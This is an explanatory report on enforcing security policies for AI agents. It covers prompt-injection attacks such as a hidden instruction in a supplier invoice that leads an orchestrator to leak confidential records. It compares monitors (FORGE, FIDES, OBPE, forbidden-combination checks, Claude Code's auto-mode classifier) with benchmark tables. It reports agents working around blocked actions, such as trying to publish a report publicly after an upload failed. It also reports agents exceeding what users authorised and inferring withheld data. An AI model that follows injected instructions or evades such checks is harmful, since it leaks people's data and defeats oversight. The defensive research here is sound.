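| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did the permitted work, with no security failure or disclosure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

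The prompt rules made the agents more discreet in their answers but did little to keep protected data away from them, whereas OBPE kept it out. When the researchers gave each group of related tasks equal weight, OBPE reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points compared with the prompt rules alone (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). In a separate test on 20 tasks, a model playing an attacker changed tactics after each reply and caused a failure in 74.9% of runs with the prompt rules alone and 0.9% with OBPE.

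Having another model review the agent's messages was no substitute for checking tool calls before they ran. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the failure rate with this review was 58.6%, because the review came after the tools had returned data or made changes.

The drop in completed requests is harder to interpret. Twelve of the 71 tasks included a request that the policy denied or held, and the model that graded the runs marked all twelve incomplete. Only five tasks should have passed through the gateway unchanged, so the test is weak evidence of how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

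### Delay and false alarms

Checking every call takes very little time compared with running the model, which typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply. Yuan and colleagues measured AEGIS over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local machine and report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, although a chart in the same paper gives 8.1. FORGE's median delay was 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side with 32 agents running at once.

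False alarms are a bigger concern. AEGIS wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used the word "or" in a way that resembles an SQL injection. If false alarms occurred at random at that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls per task would hit at least one in about 45% of its tasks.

AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but this is weak evidence because the attacks were assembled from documented techniques, and AEGIS checks for similar known patterns. Yuan and colleagues, who assembled the attacks, acknowledge that it may miss new variants.

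### After a refusal

When a tool call is refused, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and the model chooses what to do next, whereas a conventional program often stops. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, FORGE returned an explanation with each refusal on τ²-Bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark on which Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard. One of its rules blocks a flight booking that includes checked bags if the customer never asked for any. After this refusal, the agent can correct the booking and try again.

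The test covered 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with four trials of each task for every model. All the agents had the company's policy in their prompts, whether or not they used FORGE.

| Agent's model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
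| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Mean | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Almost all of the airline gain came from the 33 combinations of task and model, out of 150, in which FORGE blocked at least one action. Success in those rose by 31.1 percentage points, so agents blocked from a violation often went on to finish the task correctly. Only Gemini did worse, with a small drop in success in both domains. The share of airline tasks it completed in all four trials fell further, from 76% to 68%, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 50.

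Explaining a refusal also reveals the rules to an attacker. OBPE reports only that the call failed, without naming the rule. This protects the policy but gives an honest agent less information, and Millstone and colleagues didn't compare it with explaining refusals. A sensible compromise might be to explain ordinary business rules, such as those about baggage, but not the rules that protect secrets.

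The agent may also try something worse after a setback. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but another check stopped it. When Claude Code refuses a call, it therefore also instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user what to do.

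Partial refusals can mislead in a less obvious way. If a gateway removes some of the third-quarter records before the orchestrator receives them, the orchestrator may add up the rest and give Ana a wrong total without any caveat. The gateway could warn that the list is incomplete, but Millstone and colleagues point out that the warning may itself reveal that protected records exist.

### Asking a person

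When a rule requires a person's approval, that approval must apply to the call that runs. Suppose Ana approves an email to Ben that contains a two-page summary. If the system records only that she approved an email to Ben, the orchestrator could attach the full records before sending it. Millstone and colleagues therefore require each approval to apply to a complete and unalterable copy of the held call. Redpanda's production system stores the approver's identity, the policy version and a digest of the request, which is a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. It then releases only the approved call. The paper doesn't test this feature, and the released prototype can hold a call but can't resume it.

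The approver also needs the authority to approve the call. Ana shouldn't be able to approve a payroll query that she couldn't run herself, and in OBPE no approval can override a denial in the owner policy.

Approvals should also expire and work only once. The facts behind an approval may change while the call waits, for instance if Ben moves to a competitor. In an example policy by Millstone and colleagues, a change to a critical issue waits up to an hour for the lead engineer on call to answer, and OBPE denies it if no answer arrives. AEGIS allows five minutes, during which the agent does nothing else. A short limit lets the reviewer decide on current information, but it also pressures a busy reviewer to click without reading.

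Many people approve permission requests without checking them carefully. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic, but most of those are for harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replacing the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

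The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than developers with their own code. Anthropic was also about to make an alternative to these requests the default. Even so, the drop over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading repeated questions. Users seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. For Ana, one question about which records may go to which people would probably be more useful than twenty about single steps.

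### Having a model judge the call

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks most calls in the user's place. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it in March, and in August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans.

Auto mode first checks each call against fixed rules that allow actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. The user can add other rules, but auto mode sets aside any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The remaining calls go to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the call again, reasoning step by step.

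The classifier can catch mistakes that would be hard to describe in a fixed rule. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The tool and its arguments were ordinary, but the user hadn't chosen that job.

The classifier judges what the user authorised from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it withholds the tools' results because they may contain injected instructions. Without this information, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a job number through a query or made it up.

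When an orchestrator delegates work to a sub-agent, the classifier also checks the instruction. The sub-agent receives this instruction in place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested would appear to have the user's authority.

Anthropic published these error rates with its account of the design:

| Test | Error | Quick decision only | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
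| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. But it represents only about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

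Later results look better. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model.

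Outside firms supplied the attacks for two further tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, helped Anthropic find and fix weaknesses, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is limited evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when Anthropic's newest models ran without it.

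A model is therefore a reasonable replacement for a person who clicks through every request, but a poor one for a fixed ban. A rule against outside email addresses gives the same result every time, and the security team can read it. The classifier might accept the supplier's address if something Ana wrote earlier sounded like permission. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. This is still less certain than a fixed rule because the classifier has to recognise such an action. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

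### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Any such check has to decide based on what the agent has done so far. Schneider worked out what this implies for a monitor that watches a program and stops it when the next step would break a policy.

Call one complete run of the program σ, and let P(σ) be true if the run is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

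1. The policy judges each run on its own. The program complies exactly when P(σ) is true for every run σ that it can produce.
2. Later steps can't repair a violation. If P is false for a partial run τ, it is false for every run that begins with τ.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for some finite opening part of σ.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. "Never email an outside address" is one, because the violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. Ordinary access control rules are also safety properties. "Eventually send Ben the summary" is not, because a run that hasn't yet sent the summary may still do so, and so there is never a step at which the monitor should intervene.

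Adding a deadline to a rule changes its classification but doesn't make it enforceable. If the orchestrator must email Ben within ten minutes, the violation happens at a definite moment, but it is caused by time passing, which a monitor can't prevent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can still use what it observes. For example, it can't stop an administrator from moving Ana to another department, but once it has registered the move, it can refuse her agent the finance records. Basin and colleagues note that their analysis also fits a system that tries a different action after a refusal, as an agent does, whereas Schneider's monitor stops the program.

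Rules about what information reveals are even harder to enforce. Suppose the company wants Ben's email to reveal nothing about payroll. Whether the email meets this rule depends partly on what the orchestrator would have written if the salaries had been different, but a monitor can observe only the run that took place. Millstone and colleagues encountered this problem with OBPE in runs where every individual call complied with the policy. In four runs, the gateway withheld an exact email address, but the agent worked it out from the person's name and the company's usual format and gave it anyway. In another, the agent filtered records by a hidden field and reported how many matched, which revealed something about the hidden values.

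The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. His monitor starts in a state that permits sending. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state and rejects every attempt to send from then on. Ana's company could similarly block all email from an orchestrator for the rest of a session once it has opened payroll data. This would stop payroll figures from leaving by email, but it would also block a harmless note to Ben about a meeting. The monitor would also have to remember that the orchestrator had opened the payroll data.

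## Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Suppose Ana's department has to correspond with outside auditors, so the company drops its ban on email to outside addresses. Her orchestrator may now both read the confidential third-quarter records and email people outside the company. If it follows the instruction in the supplier's invoice, it will read the records and then send them to the supplier. A monitor that checks each call separately will allow both, because the policy permits each one and only the combination leaks the records.

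A monitor can prevent this if it keeps some record of the session. It can log which kinds of action the agents have taken and block certain combinations. It can also track which inputs may have influenced each call, or label data and copy the labels to everything derived from it.

### Forbidden combinations

The simplest record is a list of the types of action taken so far. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps such a list and also narrows each sub-agent's scope and budget. The operator assigns each tool an action type, such as "read", "write" or "send outside", and lists pairs of types that must not occur in the same session. For Ana's company, the list would include the pair "read" and "send outside". The monitor records the type of each action it allows. Once it has recorded a "read", it refuses the email to the supplier, much as Schneider's monitor stops a program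 from sending after it has read a file.

The record covers the whole session, including sub-agents, so the orchestrator can't get around the rule by having the checker read the records.

Some leaks take more than two steps. An agent might read the records, copy them into a new document and share that document inside the company with someone who shouldn't have it. Forbidding any pair of these actions would block a lot of ordinary work, so the operator can instead forbid all three when they happen in that order. The monitor refuses any call that would complete a forbidden sequence, even if the agent did other things in between.

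### What the theorem guarantees

Muruaga proves that this method works under certain conditions. Let O be the set of outcomes that the operator wants to prevent. Suppose that every outcome o in O requires at least one particular pair of action types to occur in the session, and write N(o) for the pairs it requires. The theorem, called Composition Soundness, is:

> If X ∩ N(o) ≠ ∅ for every o ∈ O, then no sequence of calls that the monitor allows can produce any outcome in O.

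To produce o, the agents must carry out both actions of some pair in X. When an agent proposes the later action, the earlier one is already in the record, so the monitor blocks the later one and the agents cannot produce o.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- **X is complete.** If the records could also leave through a web form, and the operator has classed that tool as "write", the pair {read, send outside} doesn't cover it.
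- **The monitor decides one call at a time.** If one sub-agent proposes to read the records just as another proposes an outside email, two simultaneous checks could each find an empty record and allow both calls.
- **X stays fixed during the session.** Otherwise an agent could wait for a forbidden pair to disappear.

An exemption also weakens the guarantee in practice. If Ana asks the orchestrator to read the records and send a summary to the auditors, her task needs both halves of the forbidden pair. Muruaga lets the task's declared purpose lift the ban on such a pair, but only before the session starts. The theorem still holds for the remaining pairs, but the task that most needs this protection against leaks loses it. The exemption does not apply to forbidden sequences.

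The record also ends with the session. In one of Muruaga's own tests, an agent read the data in one session and sent it in another, and the monitor allowed both actions.

Software can help the operator check whether X is complete. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system that also supports forbidden combinations and includes a policy analyser. The analyser checks every pair of permissions and reports whether an agent could hold access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it classified all 28 pairs, six of them forbidden, and found no way for an agent to hold both. It also found that no agent could delete a customer, because the rule on what had to happen first conflicted with the rule on combinations. However, the analyser can't detect a tool that the operator has described wrongly.

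### How well forbidden combinations work

Muruaga tested the monitor on three benchmarks. One of them, InjecAgent, contains 544 attacks that steal data and 510 that do direct harm. The tests on InjecAgent and ASB ran without a language model. Muruaga took the agent's earlier steps from the benchmark and checked whether the monitor would refuse the attacker's call, so every attack counts as successful without the monitor.

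In the AgentDojo test, Muruaga assumed that the attacker controls the model completely. The test covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, and in each one it inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call.

| Benchmark | Attack | Success without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Data theft, with one forbidden pair missing | 100% | 39.9% |
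| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | All attacks | 100% | 15.0% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction, such as deleting a file | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation, such as adding a calendar event | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The jump from 0% to 39.9% shows how much the results depend on a complete list. Many direct-harm attacks need only one action, so there is no combination to forbid. The failures on ASB came from incorrect action types. The benchmark labels two data-export tools as "write", and Muruaga reports that the existing pairs would have blocked both if they had been labeled correctly.

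On AgentDojo, the monitor checked for forbidden combinations and also compared each action with the declared purpose of the task. The second check produced most of the reduction in destruction and manipulation, but it can't stop an attack that uses the same type of action as the task. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 12 created a calendar event during a task whose purpose already allowed that type of action.

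The monitor also interfered with legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it reduced the share of user tasks completed in AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases by 13.9 percentage points. The loss was 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved the calls that needed approval. This loss ranged across domains from nothing for travel to 13 points for Slack.

Muruaga also ran Progent, the system from Shi and colleagues whose rules test the arguments of each call, on AgentDojo with the same model and handwritten policies. No attack succeeded against either system. Progent completed more tasks under attack, by a weighted average of 1.6 points, a margin Muruaga had decided in advance to treat as a tie. The test used a version of Progent from before it checked policy expansions. The result is no evidence that remembering earlier actions stops more AgentDojo attacks than good rules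 about arguments do. The advantage of forbidden combinations is that the operator doesn't need to know every safe recipient in advance.

*Bounded Agents* is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the policies and designed the attacks meant to defeat them. The proofs are simple enough to check by hand, but the test results need independent confirmation.

### Tracing what influenced a call

Like Schneider's rule, a forbidden pair blocks harmless messages. It also blocks harmless reads, because it applies in either order. For example, the orchestrator couldn't read a record after emailing an auditor, even though the email can't contain what the orchestrator hadn't yet read.

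FORGE, the monitor from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can draw finer distinctions because it records what may have influenced each call. It stores this provenance as an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event, and an arrow leads from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Suppose the orchestrator reads the invoice, has the checker compare it with the confidential ledger, and then follows the hidden instruction. Leaving out the calls that fetched the documents, the graph has six events:

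| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ana asks for a checked summary | Nothing earlier |
| e2 | The database returns the supplier's invoice to the orchestrator | e1 |
| e3 | The orchestrator tells the checker what to check | e1, e2 |
| e4 | The database returns the ledger to the checker | e3 |
| e5 | The checker reports to the orchestrator | e3, e4 |
| e6 | The orchestrator proposes an email to the supplier | e1, e2, e3, e5 |

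The orchestrator never opened the ledger itself, so a record of its own calls would contain no confidential data. The rules therefore have to follow the arrows. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". With slightly changed names, FORGE's rules are:

```
Tainted(x) :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

Secret(x)  :- Confidential(x).
Secret(x)  :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).

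Deny(x)    :- OutsideEmail(x), Tainted(x), Secret(x).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and the rules for secrets work the same way. The last rule blocks an outside email that may reflect both untrusted text and confidential data. When the orchestrator proposes the email, the policy engine has these facts, among others:

```
Untrusted(e2).      Confidential(e4).    OutsideEmail(e6).
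DependsOn(e6, e2).  DependsOn(e5, e4).   DependsOn(e6, e5).
```

It derives the refusal in three steps:

1. The invoice e2 is untrusted, so it is tainted. The email e6 depends on it, so e6 is tainted too.
2. The ledger e4 is confidential, so it is secret. The checker's report e5 depends on the ledger, and the email depends on the report, so both are secret.
3. The email is going outside and is both tainted and secret, so the engine derives `Deny(e6)` and FORGE blocks it.

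If the orchestrator had read only the ledger and Ana had asked it to write to the auditors, the email would be secret but not tainted, and this rule would allow it. In effect, the operator trusts Ana, but not the supplier, to decide what to disclose.

FORGE's developers tested the rule by giving a GPT-4.1 mini agent a document with hidden instructions disguised as a compliance audit. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. It sent none when the rule was in place, and it still completed the five harmless tasks.

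The same graph can support rules that require an earlier event. In a test with Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot Chat, FORGE let the agent publish code only after security scans had covered every recent edit, so a scan from before the last edit didn't count.

### When agents work in parallel

A single log in order of time leads to wrong decisions when several agents work at once, though it is easier to keep than a graph. Suppose one sub-agent reads the ledger at 10:01. At 10:02 another sub-agent, which has read only the invoice, proposes an email telling the supplier that the invoice has arrived. A rule based on the log would block the email because the ledger comes before it. But the second sub-agent never received anything from the ledger, so the graph has no path from the ledger to the email.

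Now suppose that before the email is sent, the sub-agent that read the ledger sends the other a message containing some figures. That message creates a path from the ledger to the email, so the rule blocks the email. The email follows the reading in both cases, so the monitor can't distinguish a harmless email from a leak by timing alone. A separate log for each agent would prevent the false alarm, but the monitor would miss the leak unless it also tracked messages between the agents.

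FORGE uses a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events unordered. One event comes before another if the same agent or service produced them in that order, if the first is a message that an agent received before producing the second, or if the first is a tool call and the second is its result. An event also comes before another if a chain of these relations leads from the first to the second. FORGE adapts this order from Leslie Lamport's "happens-before" relation for distributed systems.

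The graph must also be up to date when the monitor uses it. FORGE delays its decision until the policy engine has received every event that leads to the proposed call. This can still fail if one function starts several parallel tasks and FORGE doesn't record their messages separately, because the engine may then decide from an incomplete graph.

### Where an argument came from

The graph shows everything that may have influenced a call, which usually includes more than what actually influenced it. FORGE can't observe how a language model uses its input, so it treats each new message from the model as dependent on everything the model received. As a result, once the orchestrator has received the invoice and the ledger figures, the rule above blocks every outside email, including the one to the auditors that Ana asked for.

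A more precise rule checks the arguments of the call. In its AgentDojo tests, FORGE used a policy that let an agent send a message after reading untrusted text only if the address came from a trusted source, such as the user's request or a list kept by the operator. The auditor's address would pass if Ana had typed it, but the supplier's would fail if it appeared only in the invoice. This rule checks only where the message goes, so on its own it would let the agent email payroll figures to the auditor.

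Deletions, payments and similar actions need more than a trusted address. The user must have asked for that kind of action, and the policy must be able to trace the particular target. Tracing the target is difficult when the user identifies it indirectly, for example by asking the agent to delete the largest file. The file's name then comes from a list of all the files, returned by a tool. FORGE finds the largest file on the list and requires the agent's choice to match.

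This check still had two loopholes. If the agent listed the files again after deleting the right one, the next-largest file became the largest, and the agent could delete that too. A search that returned only the attacker's file also made that file the largest in the results. FORGE's developers therefore added a rule that refuses the deletion if a different file is the largest in any list the agent has received.

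Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a simpler version of the same idea in AgentCap. The operator marks arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and labels the tools and fields that return untrusted text. AgentCap tracks the values from each source and refuses a sensitive argument if it comes only from untrusted text. For example, it accepts a recipient that appears in an untrusted invoice if the user also named that recipient.

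### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and computes new labels when a program combines data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES.

A FIDES label can record who may read the data and whether its source is trusted. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read the ledger, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read the budget. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. In general, for data x and y:

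- readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- The combination is trusted only if both x and y are trusted.

Combining data can therefore only make a label stricter. A language model's output receives the combined label of everything in the model's context, for the same reason that FORGE draws an arrow from every message the model received.

FIDES can then enforce two policies before a tool call:

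1. **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences may run only if the context that produced it and all its arguments are trusted.
2. **Permitted flow:** data whose permitted readers are S may go to recipients R only if R ⊆ S.

The permitted-flow policy alone wouldn't stop the invoice from influencing the orchestrator, but it would limit the damage. The hidden instruction might cause an unwanted email to Ben about information he is already allowed to read, but it couldn't cause the ledger to be sent to the supplier.

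The trusted-action policy is much more restrictive. As soon as the orchestrator reads the invoice, its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer send Ana's summary to anyone. FIDES deals with this by keeping untrusted data out of the main model's context. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. For Ana's request, the steps would be:

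1. The orchestrator reads the third-quarter records. FIDES stores them as `records_0`.
2. The orchestrator asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise `records_0`. FIDES stores the answer as `summary_0`.
3. The orchestrator calls the mail tool with Ben's address and `summary_0` as the text.

The instruction in the invoice can distort the summary, but it can't determine the recipient or trigger another call, because the orchestrator never reads the instruction. The company can then use a slightly looser policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text.

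Like Conseca's isolation from untrusted text, this fails when the agent's next steps depend on that text, as in "do the tasks on my to-do list". As a partial remedy, FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a policy may let it influence the next step.

Zhou and Zhang point out that one bit can still matter a great deal. If that bit indicates whether someone has approved a draft for release outside the company, a false "yes" is enough to release it. The monitor must also check that the source has the authority to give that approval.

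Under FIDES, an agent's choice of actions can also reveal confidential data. If the orchestrator emails the auditors only when the ledger shows a loss, the email's arrival reveals the loss even if its text does not. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block almost every visible action after an agent reads confidential data. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive and track only data that passes directly from one value to another.

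CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from data more strictly. It writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks the policy at every tool call. The check can therefore depend on where the data came from, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains. That paper also criticises the choice of Python because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about its information flows.

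Separating instructions from data is harder with several agents, because one agent's message to another may mix the two. Zhou and Zhang describe an extension called multi-CaMeL that sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so the data never enters the receiving planner's instructions.

### What each approach costs

FORGE can enforce FIDES's label rules as well as its own provenance rules, so its developers compared the two on AgentDojo with the same GPT-4o agent. For the results in the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that helped in every setup. The figures are averages over five runs of the full benchmark, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. With the tool filter, a model reads the user's request and chooses which tools to permit.

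| Setup | Attack success | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 seconds |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 seconds |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 seconds |
| FORGE with FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 seconds |

The two sets of FORGE rules were about equally secure, and most of the attacks still counted as successful did no damage. One Slack attack counts as successful if the agent attempts certain calls, even though FORGE blocked them all. Excluding those cases, attack success was 0.2% with provenance rules and 0.3% with FIDES rules. In the other successful attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call.

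The difference in utility comes almost entirely from refusals. With provenance rules, FORGE refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 runs without attacks, and the agent still completed the task in 36 of those 151. With FIDES rules, it refused a call in 287 runs, and the agent completed the task in only 10 of them. In the runs without a refusal, the agent completed about 80% of tasks under the provenance rules and 76% under the FIDES rules. The FIDES rules block every consequential call after the agent has read untrusted text, so retrying with different arguments rarely helps. Under the provenance rules, the agent can often continue if the user named the recipient or target.

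The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because the test used AgentDojo's standard agent and apparently left out the variables that keep untrusted text away from the main model. Costa and colleagues report that, with policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Gains of that size would close only part of the gap, although the two tests are too different to combine their results confidently.

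The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was about 21 percentage points lower with the provenance rules than without a monitor, and somebody has to write a rule for each way users identify a target. In three runs without the repeated request, the agent booked an expensive Paris hotel that the attacker had chosen. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the dates matched the user's, but the rules didn't cover the user's price limit. The tool filter might be the better choice for an agent that only drafts replies to customers, but if an agent can make payments, the lower attack success under the provenance rules is probably worth the lost tasks.

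Models newer than GPT-4o may respond differently to both attacks and refusals. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with GPT-4o and with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model:

| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
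| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 lost almost no utility under attack, though its utility without attacks fell by 7.2 points. This is a much smaller loss than FORGE's, but each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's tools and user tasks, so the rules suited the work but might not suit a general assistant's. AgentCap also combines argument checks, forbidden combinations and several other rules, and the main tests don't separate their effects.

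Some successful attacks on GPT-4o exploited arguments not marked as sensitive and untrusted text in unlabelled fields. GPT-5.4's 0% doesn't prove that those gaps have closed, since a stronger model may not have proposed the calls that would exploit them. Muruaga's method of inserting the attacker's call directly would test this, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't report such a test on either benchmark.

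## Narrowing permissions when an agent starts a sub-agent

FORGE and AgentCap check a call after an agent has proposed it. A company can also limit a sub-agent's permissions when it starts, so that many harmful calls would fail whatever happened earlier in the session. In Ana's company, the checking sub-agent received nearly all of the orchestrator's tools, although it only needed to read the third-quarter records and the draft.

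Suppose the company now limits the orchestrator to reading and sending the Q2 and Q3 finance files. It also defines a role for checking agents. Because the HR department uses the same role, the role allows reading and writing both the Q3 finance files and the HR files. When the orchestrator (the parent) starts a checker (the child), the system has to work out the child's scope.

### Three defaults

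| Default | What the checker may do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| It inherits the parent's scope | Read and send Q2 and Q3 finance files | It can send records, which checking never requires |
| It runs under its own fixed role | Read and write Q3 finance and HR files | The parent can use it to reach HR files |
| It receives the intersection of the two | Read Q3 finance files | It may lack something that the task turns out to need |

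Inheritance is convenient because the child can do whatever the parent can. It satisfies attenuation, since authority doesn't grow, but not least privilege. An instruction hidden in the invoice could make the checker send records as easily as it could make the orchestrator send them.

A fixed role is often narrower than the parent's scope, but it can break attenuation by including permissions the parent lacks. Here, the orchestrator can't open an HR file itself, but it can tell the checker to read one and report the contents. The checker is then a confused deputy, as the orchestrator was when Ana asked it for salaries.

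The intersection avoids both problems, but somebody has to define the role well enough for the child to do its job.

### What current products do

Products mostly use the first two defaults. The table is based on Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, OpenAI's *Subagents* and Cloudflare's *Agents as tools*. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Cloudflare sells developers a platform for building agents.

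| Product | What a sub-agent starts with | Who can change it | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Every tool available to sub-agents, unless its definition lists fewer | Whoever writes the definition | The list of tools |
| Codex | The parent's sandbox and tool servers, unless its definition sets others | Whoever writes the definition, and the user during a session | The sandbox and the rules on approval |
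| Cloudflare Agents | The tools and storage given in its own code | The developer | The set of tools |

In all three, the written description of the sub-agent's job is only a prompt. One of OpenAI's examples defines a sub-agent that explores code before anyone changes it. The sub-agent has a read-only sandbox and an instruction to "stay in exploration mode". If it ignored the instruction and tried to edit a file, the sandbox would still block the edit.

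Claude Code comes closest to an intersection. Anthropic explains that its built-in sub-agents inherit the conversation's permissions, minus some tools. For a custom sub-agent, a developer can list tools to allow, tools to remove, or both. brewpirate's *Agents Overview*, an unofficial reference, says that Claude Code removes the banned tools first and applies the allow list to what is left, so a tool on both lists stays banned. The definition can also restrict which other sub-agents the custom sub-agent may start. But these lists contain tool names, so if one tool reads both Q2 and Q3 files, they can't limit a checker to the Q3 files.

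Codex relies on a sandbox that the operating system enforces. By default, it has no network access and can usually touch only the current project, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. If the user changes the parent's sandbox or approval settings during a session, Codex reapplies those changes after loading the child's role, according to a guide on HexDocs, a documentation site for Elixir. A user who loosens the parent's sandbox may therefore also loosen it for a sub-agent defined as read-only, whereas intersecting the parent's and child's permissions would keep the stricter setting.

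An organisation can limit how far anyone loosens the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which describes the company's own use of Codex, shows a requirements file that permits only two sandbox modes, one for reading and one for writing within the project.

Cloudflare's design gives each sub-agent a fixed role. The parent calls the child as a tool, sends it an input and receives a summary. The child's own code defines its tools, regardless of which tools the parent may use, so the developer has to make sure that a parent without payroll access can't call a child that has it.

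### Intersecting two scopes

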